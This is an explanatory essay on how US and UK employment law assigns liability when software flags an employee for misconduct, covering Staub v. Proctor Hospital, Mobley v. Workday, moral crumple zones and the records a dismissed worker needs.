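A US discrimination claim often depends on the decision-maker's motive. This is a problem for the employee if the person who signed the dismissal had no bad motive but relied on someone who did. The US Supreme Court dealt with such a case in *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011).

Janice Mulally, who supervised the hospital technician and Army reservist Vincent Staub, resented his absences for military training and asked a colleague to help her "get rid of him". In January 2004 she gave him a disciplinary warning for leaving his work area. Staub said that the rule she cited didn't exist and that he hadn't broken it anyway. Three months later Mulally's boss, Michael Korenchuk, told the head of human resources, Linda Buck, that Staub had disobeyed the warning by leaving his desk without telling a supervisor. Staub said he had left Korenchuk a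 voicemail. Buck read Staub's personnel file and fired him. When Staub complained that Mulally had invented the grounds for the warning, Buck didn't ask Mulally about it. The hospital disputed much of Staub's account, but a jury believed him.

Nobody claimed that Buck was hostile to reservists. Lawyers call this a *cat's paw* case, after a fable in which a monkey flatters a cat into pulling chestnuts out of a fire, then takes the chestnuts while the cat is left with a burned paw.

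An appeals court had ruled for the hospital because Buck looked beyond what the two supervisors told her. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that an employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of hostility to military service, intends the act to lead to a dismissal or similar harm, and the act is a *proximate cause* of that harm, meaning that the link isn't too remote. Someone else's judgement in between doesn't automatically break the link. The court left open whether Staub could keep the $57,640 the jury had awarded him, because the jury was given slightly different instructions. The law in the case protects reservists, but the court noted that it is very similar to Title VII, the main federal statute against discrimination at work by race, sex or religion.

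### What an independent investigation cures

The hospital argued that an independent investigation should clear an employer, but the court refused to adopt that rule. An investigation protects the employer if it leads to a dismissal for reasons unrelated to the biased report, and the employer must prove that it did. If the investigator considers the report without establishing that the dismissal was entirely justified without it, the bias may still be a cause. If the investigator relies on facts from the biased supervisor, the employer has in effect delegated the fact-finding to that supervisor.

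Suppose Leo is a reservist, and his supervisor, Karl, resents his training weekends. The software flags ten similar jokes by members of the team. Karl sends only Leo's to Grace, hoping she will fire him, and adds that Leo has seemed unstable lately. If Grace dismisses Leo on that basis, he has a good argument under *Staub* that the employer is liable, even though the flag came from software and Grace bore him no ill will.

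If Grace interviews three colleagues whom Karl picked and reads a file that Karl wrote, her investigation relies mostly on Karl's evidence. If she separately discovers that Leo has been stealing laptops and fires him for that, the company should be safe from liability.

Two of the eight justices who took part agreed that Staub should win but thought the rule too harsh on employers. Justice Alito would have held employers liable when the person in charge rubber-stamps a biased recommendation or ignores a warning that it may be biased. He would have protected an employer that investigated reasonably and found too little evidence to doubt the report. In his view, a decision-maker who believes a supervisor still makes the decision, just as a judge who believes a witness does. This approach is fairer to employers that try hard, but it leaves the employee to bear the harm from a bias that the investigator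 reasonably failed to find.

### Can a flag take the supervisor's place?

Now suppose there is no Karl. The software flags reservists more often because their absences look unusual, and Grace dismisses one of them after reading the flag. *Staub* probably doesn't help the reservist, because it requires someone who wanted the employee gone for an illegal reason, and the law doesn't treat a model as having such a motive. The court also said it would be "a considerable stretch" to call discrimination a motivating factor merely because an innocent decision-maker relied partly on a report prompted by discrimination.

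People who configure the software or supply its data can have motives, though. An administrator might write a rule to catch one religious group's vocabulary, or a supervisor might file false complaints knowing that the system counts them. If they do this to get people dismissed, the flag passes their bias on to HR. Proving this would require records of who wrote the rule and why.

It is harder to hold an employer liable for bias that comes from outside the company. *Discrimination by Algorithm* (Cunningham-Parmeter, 2023) examines firms that ask customers to rate workers and use algorithms to make employment decisions from the ratings. Some customers may give low ratings for racist or sexist reasons. Customers aren't supervisors with authority from the employer, and *Staub* left open whether an employer is liable even for a biased co-worker.

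The alternative is a *disparate impact* claim, which doesn't require proof of motive. The employee must show that a specific practice causes significantly worse results for a protected group, and the employer can defend the practice as necessary for the job. An employee would naturally bring this claim if, for example, a profanity classifier mistook one dialect for abuse and so caused Black employees to receive three times as many wrongful warnings. In April 2025 President Trump directed federal agencies to make enforcing disparate impact law a low priority, but Title VII itself hasn't changed (Chang 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*), so employees can still sue.

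Claims based on a disparity need numbers, but a dismissed employee usually knows about only one dismissal. In an earlier case against Uber, a man tried to show a racial disparity from his own termination, and the court wouldn't infer one from "a single data point". A job applicant who has been turned down a hundred times can use the pattern as evidence, but few people are dismissed often enough to show a pattern from their own experience.

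### Suing the vendor

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and got none. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, the software vendor, but none of the employers.

Workday replied that it only sells software. In July 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed much of the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, to continue. Federal discrimination laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and Judge Rita Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate one of their traditional functions to it. The plaintiff alleged that Workday's tools rejected some candidates and recommended others. Lin saw no reason to treat delegation to software differently from delegation to a person,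 since employers could otherwise avoid the law by automating their decisions. She dismissed the claim that Workday discriminated on purpose, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects isn't the same as intending them.

Lin distinguished Workday's tools from a spreadsheet. If an employer sorts people by birthdate in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker isn't the employer's agent, because its product takes no part in choosing whom to hire.

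An agent normally acts under someone's control. Chang argues that employers keep enough control over Workday, even though they can't see how its models work, because they can switch features off, override results or end the contract. Chang also thinks the ruling will survive a 2024 Supreme Court decision that told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, because "agent" has a settled meaning in common law.

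In June 2026 Lin went further on California's discrimination law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday can be directly liable for what it does on employers' behalf, so applicants don't first have to prove that its customers are liable.

No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, which Lin provisionally allowed to proceed as a group case in May 2025. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked her to break up that group and to refuse a wider class action, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of these people, and that applicants reported the same rejections or silence from employers that hadn't turned on the AI features. The hearing is on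 March 9, 2027.

### What carries over from hiring to discipline

Lin's reasoning extends beyond hiring. She relied on an older case that named "hiring or firing" as functions an employer might delegate, and warned that employers could hand dismissals to software too. Workday also argues that federal age discrimination law doesn't allow disparate impact claims by job applicants, as opposed to employees, but that argument wouldn't apply to someone who was fired. In July 2026 the judge refused to let Workday take the question straight to an appeals court, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* case page.

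The spreadsheet comparison would protect many vendors of misconduct software. When a customer tells Aware to flag messages containing certain executives' names, the software applies the customer's rule much as a spreadsheet would. A threat classifier that the vendor trained is closer to Workday's tools, because the vendor's model determines which messages are flagged as threats. But a person is supposed to review a flagged employee's case, whereas software may reject a job applicant before anyone sees the application. A vendor could therefore fairly say that picking messages for review isn't firing anyone. That argument is weaker for a product that recommends dismissal, and weaker still if the employer nearly always follows the recommendation.

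Some rulings in the case also shift responsibility back to employers. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, notes that the group case excludes people screened only on criteria an employer chose. The court also held that Workday needn't hand over its customers' applicant data, which is stored in password-protected accounts that Workday may not freely access. An employee who sues only the vendor of a misconduct tool could have the same trouble getting the messages and review logs.

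Even a complete victory for Mobley wouldn't help Leo, because his complaint is about a mistake, not discrimination. The vendor's classifier may have misread him for reasons unrelated to any protected group, and in that case he would still bear the loss under at-will employment.

### The employer, the manager and the investigator

When an employee has a claim, the employer is the most likely to pay, and it can't avoid liability by blaming the software. Tech Policy Press' *Assigning responsibility when AI discriminates against job applicants* describes a tribunal that took this view of an airline whose chatbot misinformed a grieving passenger about fares. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law has explicitly barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims since October 2026. Removing that defence helps only employees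 who already have a claim.

A manager who signs a dismissal may face less personal liability than they fear. In *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), a US federal appeals court held that individual supervisors aren't personally liable under Title VII or the federal age discrimination law. It reasoned that Congress had exempted small employers to protect those with limited resources, so it could hardly have meant to make individual employees liable. In the UK, unfair dismissal claims are also brought against the employer, but a manager can be personally liable for discrimination.

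Other US laws reach further. In *AI tools are putting HR leaders at personal legal risk* (Dunham, 2026), employment lawyer David Miklas points to federal laws on wages and on family and medical leave, which define "employer" broadly enough to include some HR staff. In one of his examples, an HR professional sets up software that treats protected medical absences as a trigger for termination warnings. That person could be sued individually even if the software issued the warnings automatically. A US employer that copied the Met's use of sick leave as a warning sign would put its HR staff in a similar position.

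Miklas also warns that HR staff can be personally liable for negligence in vetting a vendor or missing a disparate impact. This is hard to reconcile with *Miller* for Title VII claims, though state and local laws may differ.

An investigator on the employer's payroll is in much the same position as the manager, but an outside investigation firm might not be. Lin held that *Miller* doesn't protect companies acting as third-party agents, so an employer that hires a firm to decide misconduct cases may have delegated a traditional function to it, whether or not the firm uses AI. Baker Donelson advises investigators to keep detailed notes of how they used AI, including audits and faults that users reported, because the notes may help shield them from liability.

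### The moral crumple zone

Even if Grace, the reviewer, pays no damages, she might lose her job when the company looks for someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses that term for cases in which people blame a human who had limited control over an automated system. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. An Observer column, also titled *Moral crumple zones*, quotes a passage describing how a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator". The column's examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the safety driver in an Uber test car.

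*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) extends the idea to staff who check AI. If a medical chatbot recommends a drug that would harm the patient, the hospital blames the nurse for missing the error, and nobody asks whether the hospital should have used the chatbot.

Experiments suggest that people hold a human more responsible for a team's mistake when the human's teammate is an AI instead of another person. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which people read about a harmful mistake by a two-member team at a bank, without being told who had caused it. The difference was 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale, and it appeared even when participants imagined themselves as the human. The best-supported explanation was that people saw the AI as less autonomous, and so as less able to have done otherwise. These were imagined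 cases in which the cause was deliberately unclear, whereas a company with good logs could often find out who made the mistake.

Whether an HR officer fits Elish's description depends on how much control she has. Suppose Grace must clear 30 flags an hour, sees only summaries, and can't change the threshold. She will inevitably uphold some false flags, and the executive who bought the software and set her quota has far more influence over how many she upholds. Blaming her would be a clear case of a moral crumple zone. But if she had a free afternoon and could have opened the thread or phoned Leo, but did neither, it is fair to blame her, though the company may still deserve some blame for letting one person dismiss an employee unchecked.

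Naming Grace as the decision-maker doesn't save the company from paying damages, since it is liable for what she does at work. But under rules like California's, a company with enough human involvement has to tell the employee less about the tool. Workday's defence is that employers, not software, make the decisions. Tech Policy Press points out that the record shows an approval as a human decision, even though the reviewer saw only the system's recommendation and not the reasoning behind it.

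### The case for naming one person

The opposing view is that reviewers are more careful when everyone knows who is accountable for a decision. If a vendor, an analyst, an investigator and a manager all handle a case, each can assume that another has checked it. Corbin Carter, an employment lawyer at the US firm Mintz, says in *Take a Human to Work Day* that employers need to settle who validates AI output, who signs off on decisions and how to document the oversight. FINRA's supervision rule takes this approach by making a specified type of supervisor ultimately responsible for reviews.

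A drone experiment partly supports this view. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI limited each person to one, two, four or six actions. After the drone crashed in the last emergency, people with one option felt less responsible than the others, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. A reviewer may therefore need only a little real choice to feel responsible for the result.

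But feeling responsible didn't make people better at the task. Participants with two, four or six options were about equally accurate, and those with one option did best, because until the final emergency the AI had left them only the correct action. With a model that flags misconduct, the option left to the reviewer may be wrong. If her screen makes "uphold" easy and "reject" nearly impossible, she may feel little responsibility for a dismissal, even though everyone else blames her for it.

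Naming one person also gives that person more reason to uphold doubtful flags if the company punishes them only for missed breaches. Naming someone is a good idea if they have time to investigate, can reject the flag, and answer for wrongly upheld flags as well as missed breaches. The company should also name whoever sets the flagging threshold and the reviewers' workload, because Grace can't answer for a system that sends her 240 threads a day, even though she can answer for not opening Leo's.

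### Records a worker needs to contest a flag

A worker who thinks a flag was wrong needs to reconstruct what the software found and what the investigator saw and did in response, but most of the evidence belongs to the employer.

| Record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| The original message or data, with the full thread and any edits | A joke, a quotation, a shared account or a data error |
| The flag itself, with its date, score, threshold and the rule or policy behind it | Whether the software detected a breach or only a mood, and whether the case was borderline |
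| The model version and settings at the time, and who changed them | A faulty update, or a rule that someone wrote to target a person or group |
| The summary, labels and past flags on the investigator's screen | Missing context, or old false positives that made the new flag look worse |
| Any questions that managers put to a chatbot about the case | A leading question behind an apparently independent recommendation |
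| The review log, interview notes and written reasons | Whether anyone looked beyond the flag before deciding |
| Outcomes for other employees flagged for similar conduct | Unequal treatment, or a reviewer who never rejects a flag |
| Tests of the tool's error rates, including by group | Whether the employer knew how often it was wrong |

The most useful records for a UK unfair dismissal claim are the thread and the investigator's notes, because the tribunal will judge the investigation. For a cat's paw claim, the worker needs to know who forwarded the flag or wrote the rule. A disparate impact claim depends on the records in the last two rows.

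Test results can be particularly hard to get. In *Mobley*, the court let Workday withhold its bias tests of one tool because the company's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. According to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, that protection applies to tests run for legal advice, not tests run for business or regulatory purposes. An employer that wants to defend itself with test results would do better to run routine tests it is willing to disclose.

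Workers in the UK and EU can ask for a copy of their personal data, and in some cases an explanation of the decision. A US union can usually demand information relevant to a grievance. Most US workers without a union can get such records only by suing. But a worker may need the records to find evidence of discrimination, and without some evidence a court may dismiss the case before the employer has to produce the records.

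The records are more likely to exist in California. *From Hire to Fire* reports that the state's 2025 civil rights regulations extended employers' record-keeping duties, so they must now keep data from automated decision systems for four years. Elsewhere, a worker should write to the employer soon after the dismissal, list the records and ask it to preserve them. The list should include the version of the model that raised the flag, since a newer one may treat the same message differently.
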